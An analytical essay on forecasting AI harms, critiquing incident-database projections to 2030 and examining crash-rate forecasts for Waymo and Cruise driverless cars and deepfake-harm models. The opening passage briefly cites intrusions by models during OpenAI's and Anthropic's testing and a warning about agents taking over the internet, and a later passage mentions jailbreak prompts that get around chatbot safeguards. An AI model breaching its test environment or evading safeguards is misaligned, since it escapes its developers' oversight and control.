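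Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that AI spreads slowly through organisations also applies to defences such as filters, software updates and staff training. If a small hospital takes five years to adopt a useful AI tool, it may take as long to adopt a defence, while an attacker can use a new model in the week of its release. Slow diffusion can therefore increase harm from misuse. Narayanan recommends that governments promote the spread of AI and make society more resilient, and argues that attempts to confine the technology to a few hands would only make the eventual shocks more sudden. Whether this approach works against a given threat depends on how long defenders take to catch up, so a forecast of misuse needs an estimate of that delay as much as one of the attacker's abilities.

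Harm during development is another exception. The intrusions during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's benefits and risks arise when a system is deployed, not when it is developed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a model that can reach the internet is effectively deployed. But on that definition, deployment can begin months before the public has heard of the model, and it won't appear in any survey of adoption.

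## Forecasts of the number of AI incidents to 2030

Two public databases collect news reports of harm from AI, and researchers have used each to project the number of incidents in 2030. Both projections extrapolate from past counts without separately estimating how many people will use AI or how often it will go wrong. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that forecasters in aviation and epidemiology have long projected incidents, but that the practice is still new for AI.

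### What the two databases count

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether an AI system played a large enough part in the event to include it. They file all reports of the same event under one incident number. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harm. Stanford HAI considers its records better than automated ones, but notes that editors add cases slowly and that coverage favours English-language media and prominent events.

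The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then labels each event as an incident, in which harm occurred, or a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can count a mere warning as a hazard. In September 2026 it listed a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within a year. It also listed a call by Amodei and other executives to slow AI development as two separate hazards. A count that includes hazards therefore rises when people talk more about systems that nobody has built.

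The OECD's running total isn't stable either. It fell from about 17,600 in mid-September 2026 to about 17,000 two days later, so the OECD apparently removes or merges old entries.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked how much of this material describes actual harm. They screened the OECD's entries, merged duplicates and combined the result with the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two together.

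All these databases depend on journalists, because companies rarely report their own incidents in public. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. Even a careful merger of the databases misses incidents that the press did not cover.

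### A trend line through the AI Incident Database

In November 2025 a team at a forecasting hackathon projected that the yearly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database would rise 6- to 11-fold within five years. The team explained the forecast for general readers in January 2026.

Its main tool was Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of separate events. The method assumes that each year has an expected number of incidents, μ, and that the actual number varies around it by chance. In simplified form, the team's equation for year t is:

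log μ(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The last term is zero up to 2021 and grows afterwards, so the line can change slope that year. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the count, the expected count grows by a constant factor of e^b a year before 2021 and e^(b + c) a year after it. The team chose 2021 because recorded incidents had begun to rise sharply around then. The team also let the line bend a little and gave recent years more weight.

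The data for 2025 were incomplete, so the team divided the number of incidents recorded so far by the share of a year's incidents normally recorded by the same month, as in nowcasting. This accounts for the remaining months but does not fully correct for late reports about earlier ones, a correction the team left for later work.

A second model divided each year's total among seven types of risk, such as misinformation, discrimination and deliberate misuse. It estimated each type's share from past years' data, giving extra weight to types that had recently surged.

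The team then ran the forecast many times, randomly varying the growth rate, the yearly counts and the shares. It took the middle 90% of the results as its 90% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true figure nine times out of ten. For 2030, the interval was about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, with a median of 1,902. Deliberate misuse accounted for 691 of those 1,902 incidents and misinformation for 419.

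A 6- to 11-fold rise over five years means growth of about 43% to 62% a year. These rates depend on an odd starting point. The team divided its 2030 figures by 215, which it gave as the number for 2025, but 215 is also its total for 2024, and its median forecast for 2025 was 302. Measured from 302, the same range for 2030 is a 4- to 8-fold rise, or about 33% to 53% a year, and the median grows by about 44% a year. The headline range therefore seems to overstate the growth that the team's model predicts.

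### How well the method predicted 2022 to 2024

The team backtested its method by fitting the model only to earlier years and comparing each forecast with what happened next. It also compared the method with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Poisson forecast | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | within about 3 of the total |
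| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The Poisson model's forecasts were off by 15.7 incidents on average, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's whole advantage comes from 2024, when incidents surged. The team argues that a forecast is most useful when conditions are changing quickly. That is reasonable, but one year is weak evidence that the model forecasts better at such times.

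The baseline was also easy to beat in 2024, because a three-year average is always below a count that keeps growing. Assuming the same percentage growth as from 2022 to 2023 gives 149 × (149 ÷ 98), or 227 incidents for 2024. That forecast is off by 12, almost the same as the Poisson model's error of 11.

Hindsight may have helped the Poisson model too. The team put the change of slope at 2021 after seeing what happened in the following years. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had little reason to put one there. In the simplified equation, the data up to 2021 also contain no information about the new slope.

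All three totals fell inside the prediction intervals, but the team had adjusted the width of the intervals to achieve this. Three years would be a weak test even without this adjustment. If the outcomes are independent, intervals that are right 90% of the time have a 73% chance of containing all three, and intervals that are right only 70% of the time still have a 34% chance.

The interval for 2030 also looks too narrow. In the backtest of one-year-ahead forecasts, the width of the intervals averaged about 1.7 times the yearly total. The interval for 2030 is 1,250 incidents wide, or about 0.66 times the median. A forecast five years ahead should normally be less certain than one for the next year, so the range should probably be much wider than 6- to 11-fold.

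### Three scenarios from the OECD's data

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects the number of AI incidents to show that regulators may receive more reports than they can handle. It uses the OECD's monthly counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024, which rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

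They extended the series using exponential smoothing, which updates a running estimate each month and gives recent months the most weight. In the simplest version, the new estimate is α × the latest count + (1 − α) × the previous estimate, where α is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if α is 0.3, a previous estimate of 600 and a latest count of 800 give a new estimate of 660. Fuller versions also estimate a trend, update it in the same way and extend it into the future.

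| Scenario | Assumption about regulation | Incidents and hazards a month by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | AI spreads unchecked | More than 2,500 |
| Average | Rules slow the growth but do not stop it | About 1,000 |
| Best | Strong oversight reduces incidents after 2025 | Possibly below the 2024 level |

The spread comes from these assumptions about regulation, so it isn't a prediction interval. Cebrian and colleagues don't give probabilities for the scenarios or estimate how much any particular law would reduce harm. Their main example of an effective intervention is OpenAI's June 2023 update to ChatGPT, after which fewer "jailbreak" prompts, written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, circulated online. A developer's change to its own product is weak evidence of how national laws will affect every kind of AI harm.

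The figure of 2,500 appears in both forecasts but means different things. The hackathon team's upper limit is 2,500 incidents a year, and the worst case of Cebrian and colleagues is 2,500 incidents and hazards a month, or 30,000 a year. In terms of growth the order is reversed. A rise from 844 a month in early 2024 to 2,500 in 2030 needs only about 20% a year, which is less than half the hackathon team's lower headline rate. The two forecasts therefore disagree a good deal about the trend, and the one called a worst case is the milder of the two. (Measured from the 500 a month of late 2023, its growth is somewhat faster, at nearly 30%.)

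### The count since the forecasts were made

Stanford HAI's latest figures from the AI Incident Database are 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The 2025 total is 20% above the hackathon team's median forecast of 302. Part of the gap arises because the team used an earlier version of the data, which had only 215 incidents for 2024. Scaling the forecast up to match the later version gives 327, and the recorded total is 11% above that.

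The total for 2025 has probably grown since then. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 37 of them began in 2025, according to their listed dates. Adding these to Stanford HAI's figure gives about 400 incidents for 2025, roughly a third more than the team's median. For the same reason, it will not be possible to assess a forecast for 2026 until well into 2027.

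New entries have also become more frequent. Editors added 101 incidents to the database between August and October 2025, according to Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 466 over the twelve months to July 2026. The team's median for 2026 was 438. But some of the 466 incidents happened years before editors added them.

Atherton, who edits the database, warns that such numbers partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. The database had added 109 in the previous three months, so this search could account for more than a third of the increase.

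Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and an average of 326 a month over the preceding half-year. These figures leave out hazards, so they can't be compared directly with the 844 of early 2024, which included them. Counted without hazards, January 2026 was the highest month since the series began in 2020. The decline in the best case had not begun by then, but one month of 2026 can't rule it out or confirm the worst case.

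The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This suggests that part of the rise in its incident count comes from more reporting on AI overall. The falling share does not show that AI has become safer, because the number of news articles is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

The hackathon team's forecasts for individual types of risk were less accurate than its forecast of the total. It expected incidents of misinformation to rise from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and incidents of discrimination and toxic content to rise from 26 to 37. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that misinformation and discrimination both declined in 2025. The team also expected deliberate misuse to fall from 39% of incidents to 25%, but MIT researchers, who use a language model to classify the database's entries, found that the share of incidents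 caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The team correctly predicted that harmful relationships between people and chatbots would increase.

Sorting reports with a language model adds some error. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it uses one because there are now too many reports for people to review them all carefully. The MIT researchers say their tool agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other.

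### Limits of counting incidents

One person compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, as the hackathon team acknowledges. If that person changed jobs or became interested in another kind of harm, the trend in recorded incidents could change even if the trend in actual incidents did not. The database's editors have recently added about nine incidents a week, and they would have to add about 37 a week to reach the forecast of 1,902 for 2030. The forecast therefore depends partly on the database finding more editors or automating their work.

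The team's equation also lets growth continue forever. At 44% a year, the 1,902 incidents forecast for 2030 would become about 12,000 in 2035 and more than 70,000 in 2040. The team acknowledges that growth should slow once most people and firms already use AI, but its method cannot predict when. The method also has a rule that stops the forecast for any type of risk from falling, whatever the recent data show.

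A count gives every incident the same weight. One entry added in mid-2026 concerns a delivery robot that reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. Another concerns the messaging service Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Sidhu and colleagues list this equal weighting among the field's unsolved problems, because nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across many users is one incident or many. Total harm could change much more than the number of incidents, or in the opposite direction.

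Reporting habits are harder to correct for. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the increase, and that news reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted its entries into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. To measure the share of harm that reaches a database, researchers need a complete count from another source. Such a count is available for driverless cars because their operators must report crashes.

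### The part of the trend that depends on new models

Neither forecast separates incidents caused by today's models from those that future models will cause. Developers released many new models between 2021 and 2025, and the incidents those models caused contributed to the slope of the trend line. Anyone who extends that line to 2030 therefore assumes that new models will keep adding incidents at the same pace.

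The size of this hidden part depends on how many incidents are projected with no new models. For recorded incidents, that projection can rise because reporting becomes more thorough as well as because use grows. The table applies several growth rates to the hackathon team's figure of 302 incidents for 2025.

| Yearly growth without new models | Incidents in 2030 without new models | Share of the forecast 1,902 that depends on new models |
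|---|---|---|
| 0% | 302 | 84% |
| 10% | 486 | 74% |
| 20% | 751 | 60% |
| 30% | 1,121 | 41% |
| 44% | about 1,900 | none |

Every row is consistent with the same past totals and the same forecast, so a better fit to the data would not help to choose between the rows. Depending on the row, a government could prevent anywhere from none to 84% of incidents by restricting new models.

Booth reports that driverless vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often cited before 2023, and that deepfake video has since overtaken all three combined. According to MIT, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, after rising sharply since 2022. That would be about 181 of the 362 incidents in 2025. The yearly total grew by 264 between 2022 and 2025, so these systems may explain as much as two thirds of the increase.

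This makes the bottom row of the table unlikely, because much of the recent growth came from systems that were new or had just become much better. It does not show which of the other rows is right. Many people began using image generators some time after their release, so incidents involving these tools would have increased for a while even if developers had stopped improving them.

The same history shows that a trend line can also forecast too few incidents. A forecaster who extended the pre-2021 slope would have missed the surge that followed. If a new kind of system appears in 2027 and causes a new kind of harm, the Poisson model will again reflect that harm only after the incidents have entered the database.

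Records of which model was used in each case, and when, could narrow the range, but many cases have no such records. Booth reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, often because the victim of a scam saw only a video on Facebook or Instagram and nobody found out which tool had produced it.

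## Driverless cars: forecasting harm when the miles are counted

Regulators have collected data on both harm and use for driverless cars, which they have done for almost no other AI system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and for years it also required them to report annually how many miles the cars had driven themselves. A forecaster can therefore calculate crashes per mile and check how accurate an estimate based on a count of press reports would have been.

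The state's record has a gap. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the earlier rules applied only to cars under a testing permit. Companies carrying paying passengers under a commercial permit sent in crash reports anyway, but they did not have to file the yearly reports that contained the mileage. The April 2026 rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require companies to report both miles and collisions.

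### Three corrections to a count of incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used California's record to test whether press reports can track the risk from driverless cars. They took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, and proposed three corrections that should turn a count of incidents into a measure of risk.

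The analysis first accounts for reporting delay. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, but a few very late reports pull that average up, and the curve fitted to the delays gives a median of about 17 days. Nowcasting then raises the counts for the latest six months to allow for events not yet reported.

The next correction, for exposure, divides each month's incidents by the miles driven that month.

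The last correction is for media attention. The researchers use a regression to estimate how much the number of incidents varies with Google searches on the subject, then subtract that part. They made this correction in their companion study of deepfakes but not for cars, arguing that surges of coverage after a fatal crash are short and don't bias the record systematically.

Each month then falls into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on how far the month's figure is from the average and whether the figure is rising.

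### What the press reports missed

Press reports rose and fell only weakly with the collisions that companies had to report, which suggests that they did not track the risk. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The press count therefore accounts for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the month-to-month variation in collisions. Shifting the press series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, gave the highest correlation of all the shifts tried, 0.199, or 4% of the variation. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

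Abraham and colleagues also assigned phases from each record separately and compared them. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, but some matches will occur by luck, and luck alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.062 is close to worthless. (The paper gives the number of months as 85, although the dates it names span 74.)

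The comparison made part of this failure unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46. Even if every other month had agreed, kappa would have been only about 0.4. The two records also cover different things. The database's 75 incidents come from several places and include allegations about how Tesla described its driver-assistance system and a navigation app that reportedly sent drivers towards a wildfire. Neither belongs in a register of collisions by driverless test cars. A stricter selection of incidents might have matched California's record better, but it could hardly have matched it well with so few incidents a month.

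The clearest failure concerns Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, which stopped operating its driverless cars in October 2023. Its collisions in the DMV's record fell to almost zero, but press-reported incidents across the industry were slightly higher in the six months after the stoppage than in the six months before. The difference was not statistically significant, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in coverage. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their reason for leaving out the media correction.

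Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years that adds up to a fall of about 1.1, against an average rate of 1.67, which would be a large improvement if it were real. But the estimate is based on 39 incidents, and its p-value is 0.274. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time.

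The missing commercial miles make the decline more believable than the p-value alone makes it. Abraham and colleagues counted 23.4 million miles for all companies over those four years. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo, the largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If much of that driving is missing from the later months, the true rate fell faster than estimated. Incidents from outside California have the opposite effect if they became more common, so the size of the decline is unknown.

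Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the incidents and judge the phase for themselves. To demonstrate this, they used reports from the database to identify Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's appearance in 2022 and its departure in 2023. These dates mark the period of greatest risk fairly well. However, they had also analysed the DMV's data, so this was not a blind test, and they identified only when companies came and went, which doesn't give a forecaster a crash rate.

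### Planned miles multiplied by the crash rate

Once miles and crashes are both known, the forecast is a single multiplication:

Expected crashes = planned miles × crashes per mile

Waymo publishes the figures needed to forecast harm from its cars. It reports that by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles. Waymo's total at the end of March was 220.6 million, so the cars drove 50.7 million miles in three months. At that pace they will drive about 203 million miles in the year to June 2027.

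| Kind of crash | Number to June 2026, implied by Waymo's figures | Rate per million miles | Expected in the next 203 million miles | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 136 | 111 to 161 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 59 | 42 to 76 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 2 | 0 to 6 |

The same crash can count in all three rows. The intervals reflect only chance variation in next year's crashes and in the past crashes used to estimate the rate. The cars, the cities and the amount of driving are assumed to stay the same, so this is close to a no-new-model projection with use held constant.

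A rough backtest over half a year supports the method. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles, and the company claimed they had been in 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 119 injury crashes, or 0.70 per million miles. In the first half of 2026 the cars drove about 101 million more miles. At the earlier rate they would have had 71 injury crashes, and the June figures imply they had about 64. For airbag crashes, the same calculation predicts 28, and there were about 33. Both errors are within what chance would produce.

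This tests only the crash rate, because it uses the miles that the cars actually drove. The mileage would also have been easy to forecast. Waymo reported that its cars were then driving over 4 million miles a week, which comes to at least 104 million in half a year.

All these figures come from the company whose safety is in question. Outsiders can check the crash counts, because Waymo takes them from reports that federal rules require it to file, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an independent estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged 22% of them serious enough for a police report. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human, over about 50 million miles, or 1.3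 per million miles. The researchers had mileage only for Waymo, so they could not calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company, and forecasters outside those companies have the same problem.

The choice of which outcome to forecast matters as much as the source. The State Assembly's background paper counts 927 crashes that driverless-car companies reported to federal regulators in a single year. Most were minor. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. A forecast of all reported crashes would be larger and more precise than a forecast of injuries, but less informative about harm.

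The 136 injury crashes are also a gross figure. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the same streets have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, which would be about 765 over 203 million miles. If every Waymo trip replaced a trip by an ordinary car, the fleet would prevent more than 600 injury crashes a year. It would prevent fewer if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. A forecaster has to decide whether to report the harm in crashes involving Waymo cars or the change in total harm on the roads, because by Waymo's estimates total harm falls even though its cars are involved in some injury crashes.

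Driverless cars can cause harm without crashing. In San Francisco, they have stopped in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles, and the DMV learned of these stoppages only from social media and the news. The April 2026 rules require companies to report them. Until enough reports accumulate, forecasts of blocked ambulances will have no better basis than press reports.

### Why deaths remain hard to forecast

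Deaths are so rare that hundreds of millions of miles may pass without one. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a rate at the limit would have produced such a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human rate.

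Kalra and Paddock reached the same number in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, by treating each mile as a separate trial. They noted that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, less than 4 million short of that distance, or about a week's driving at its present pace.

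Driving 275 million miles settles the question only if nobody has died. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The California State Assembly counts two deaths in crashes that driverless-car companies have reported to federal regulators since 2021. The count covers all companies, and a report doesn't mean that the driverless car was at fault. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but gives no separate death rate, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

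A very safe fleet can easily fail this test. If driverless cars cause 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the chance of at least one death within 275 million miles is still 45%.

Passing it would not give much of a forecast either. It would show that the death rate is probably between zero and 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the expected number of deaths over the next 203 million miles would be between zero and 2.2. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to provide an estimate of a rate of 1.09 to within 20%. That would take 43 years at Waymo's present pace. If a fleet were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The software would change many times over those miles, so the result would describe a mixture of systems, most of them long out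 of use.

The comparison with human drivers is only approximate. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. The American death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Forecasters can try to make up for the small number of deaths by assuming a fixed ratio between deaths and injuries, which are more common. But driverless cars may avoid some kinds of crash much better than others, which would change the ratio. Forecasters can also use simulation, which Kalra and Paddock recommended as a supplement to road tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced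 the other driver. However, Waymo was testing its own product, and the simulations include only crashes that human drivers have already had, so they would miss deaths from new kinds of failure.

### What breaks the projection

New software can change the crash rate overnight in every car that receives it. Waymo's published rate pools all its software releases, and more than a third of the miles used to calculate it were driven in the first half of 2026. If the latest release is better or worse than the average, the difference will appear in the rate only after tens of millions more miles. Strictly speaking, each release is a new system, so a forecast for driverless cars a year ahead depends partly on software that nobody has written yet.

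Cars that share software can also fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights had gone out. The prediction intervals in the table assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable when one car is hit from behind but not when a single flaw affects a whole fleet. The intervals should therefore be wider, especially at the upper end.

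Crash rates also vary by city, which makes harm in new places harder to forecast. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles is 0.52 in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Over 203 million miles, Austin's rate would give a forecast of 106 injury crashes and Los Angeles's rate would give 175, both outside the interval of 111 to 161. None of the cities where the cars already drive has much snow, so the record contains no evidence on how often the cars would crash in a northern winter. California's new rules also allow driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, for which car data are a poor guide.

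A fleet can also stop operating, as Cruise's did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video that paused before the dragging. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month. Projecting that rate over the next year would have given 72 to 96 collisions, but the actual number was close to zero because the cars had stopped driving, not because their crash rate had changed.

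The same could happen to the forecast of 136 injury crashes for Waymo. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that regulators ground the fleet for the whole year should lower the expected number to 122, although the actual number would probably be either about 136 or zero. The forecaster can't calculate that 10% from past mileage, and has to judge how regulators would act and what kind of crash would provoke them. Before it withdrew Cruise's permits, the California DMV could only persuade the company to halve its fleet. It can now order limits on a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, so smaller cuts in mileage may become more common than complete shutdowns.

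## Deepfakes: forecasting harm from tools that cannot be recalled

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or voice recording that imitates a real person. Several of the best-known programs for making deepfakes are free to download, and anyone with a copy can keep using it after the author deletes the original. Regulators therefore cannot stop these programs the way they could stop Cruise's driverless taxis, which one company ran. The harm from the programs would continue whatever developers built next.

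### How long a copied tool does harm

Abraham and colleagues point out that people had copied the main deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could act. No company controls those copies, and the users are often anonymous. By contrast, Uber suspended all its driverless tests immediately after a fatal crash in 2018.

A projection of deepfake harm that assumes no new models depends on how long old tools remain useful. Abraham and colleagues assume that a tool's importance halves every 24 months as it becomes obsolete, and they also tried halving times of 6 and 12 months. From February to September 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month. The table shows how that number would fall if all of these incidents came from copied tools, incidents declined in proportion to the tools' importance, and no new tool appeared.

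| Time for a tool's importance to halve | Incidents a month after two years | Total further incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 | 114 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 229 |
| 24 months | 6.6 | 457 |
| Never | 13.2 | no limit |

The total is the starting rate multiplied by the half-life and divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Abraham and colleagues chose these half-lives rather than measuring them, so a forecaster can't yet tell from the record which row is closest.

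Some deepfakes also come from services that an operator can withdraw. Atherton lists an incident from December 2025 in which Grok reportedly produced sexualised images of adults and minors without their consent. Grok runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can restrict it or switch it off. Atherton's lists include about 77 deepfake incidents dated between November 2025 and May 2026. Only four of the incident titles name the tool, and all four name hosted services, so the lists don't show how many of the 77 incidents involved copied tools and how many involved hosted ones.

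Harm can also decrease while the tools stay in circulation. Atherton describes deepfakes as the front end of a larger fraud business, which relies on social networks' targeted advertising to reach victims and on other channels to collect their money. If a social network blocked the advertisements, fewer people would see the fakes, even if the network could do nothing about the software.

Abraham and colleagues think action by platforms works better than international declarations and broad laws. They compared the three months before each of 22 measures with the three months after. After TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002). They found no significant change after the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which governments signed at a summit on AI safety, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force. But in 2020 the database contained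 only about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so each three-month window around TikTok's change should have held about one incident or none, far too few to show that the policy worked.

### GitHub stars as a measure of use

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues needed a stand-in for exposure. They used the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Their index covers six programs for swapping faces and two for cloning voices, and older stars count for less:

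Index in month t = the sum, over all earlier months s, of (stars given in month s) × 0.5^((t − s) ÷ 24)

For example, 10,000 stars given this month count as 10,000 in the index now, 5,000 in two years and 2,500 in four. Abraham and colleagues then rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100.

GitHub stars measure a tool's use less well than miles travelled measure the use of driverless cars. Stars reflect interest among GitHub users, and a fraudster can make thousands of videos with a tool without starring it. A tool may also gain stars because it was in the news, so the index partly measures publicity. The index leaves out hosted services such as Grok.

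The rescaled index runs from 10 to 100, so it can't grow more than tenfold. If real use grew a hundredfold and incidents grew with it, the calculation would count most of the growth in incidents as a rise in risk.

The choice of stand-in for use can reverse the conclusion. Deepfake incidents averaged 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025 and 13.2 a month from February 2025 onward. Between the same two periods, the adjusted risk fell from 0.69 standard deviations above its long-run average to 0.05, because the eight tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes became less harmful per use or the index grew faster than use did, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

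### A lasting rise with an uncertain date

The study covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To separate changes in risk from changes in use and publicity, Abraham and colleagues fitted a regression to the monthly counts:

log μ(t) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media(t) + log exposure(t)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of incidents in month t, and media(t) is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". The model is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more from month to month than a Poisson model allows. Exposure has no coefficient, so doubling the exposure index doubles the expected number of incidents. The two time terms allow the trend to curve. Months with searches one standard deviation higher had 88% more incidents, but this could be chance (p = 0.121).

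The adjusted risk is the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents. If the model predicts 4 incidents and 6 occur, it is log(6 ÷ 4), or about 0.41. The adjusted risk doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the expected count already includes a trend over time. It can stay level while harm per use keeps rising.

Abraham and colleagues then searched this series for lasting shifts. Their algorithm, PELT, divides the series into periods and minimises the following cost:

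Cost = the squared distances of all months from the average of their period + a penalty for each break

It finds fewer, longer periods as the penalty rises. Abraham and colleagues adopted three periods, the most common result across 20 penalty settings.

| Period | Incidents a month | Adjusted risk, in standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
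| March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |

On this reading, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The rise itself is not in serious doubt, since the raw counts alone increased twentyfold.

The date of the break is much less certain. The database contains only about ten deepfake incidents from October 2021 to December 2022, so a few more or fewer could move the break. A lower penalty gives five periods, with the jump in January 2023. Abraham and colleagues also varied the half-life of the stars. The break fell in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 with 24 months, although the main analysis also used 24 months and put the break in March 2022. Because the estimated date varies by up to 16 months, the method can't give much early warning.

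A separate analysis sorted the 43 months by how high the risk was and which way it was moving, and put 13 of them in low-risk groups. Abraham and colleagues call the whole period "unmitigated" because they found no outside measure that had permanently lowered the risk. Under the rules they used for driverless cars, it would count as "endemic and mitigated", because the risk drifted slightly downwards.

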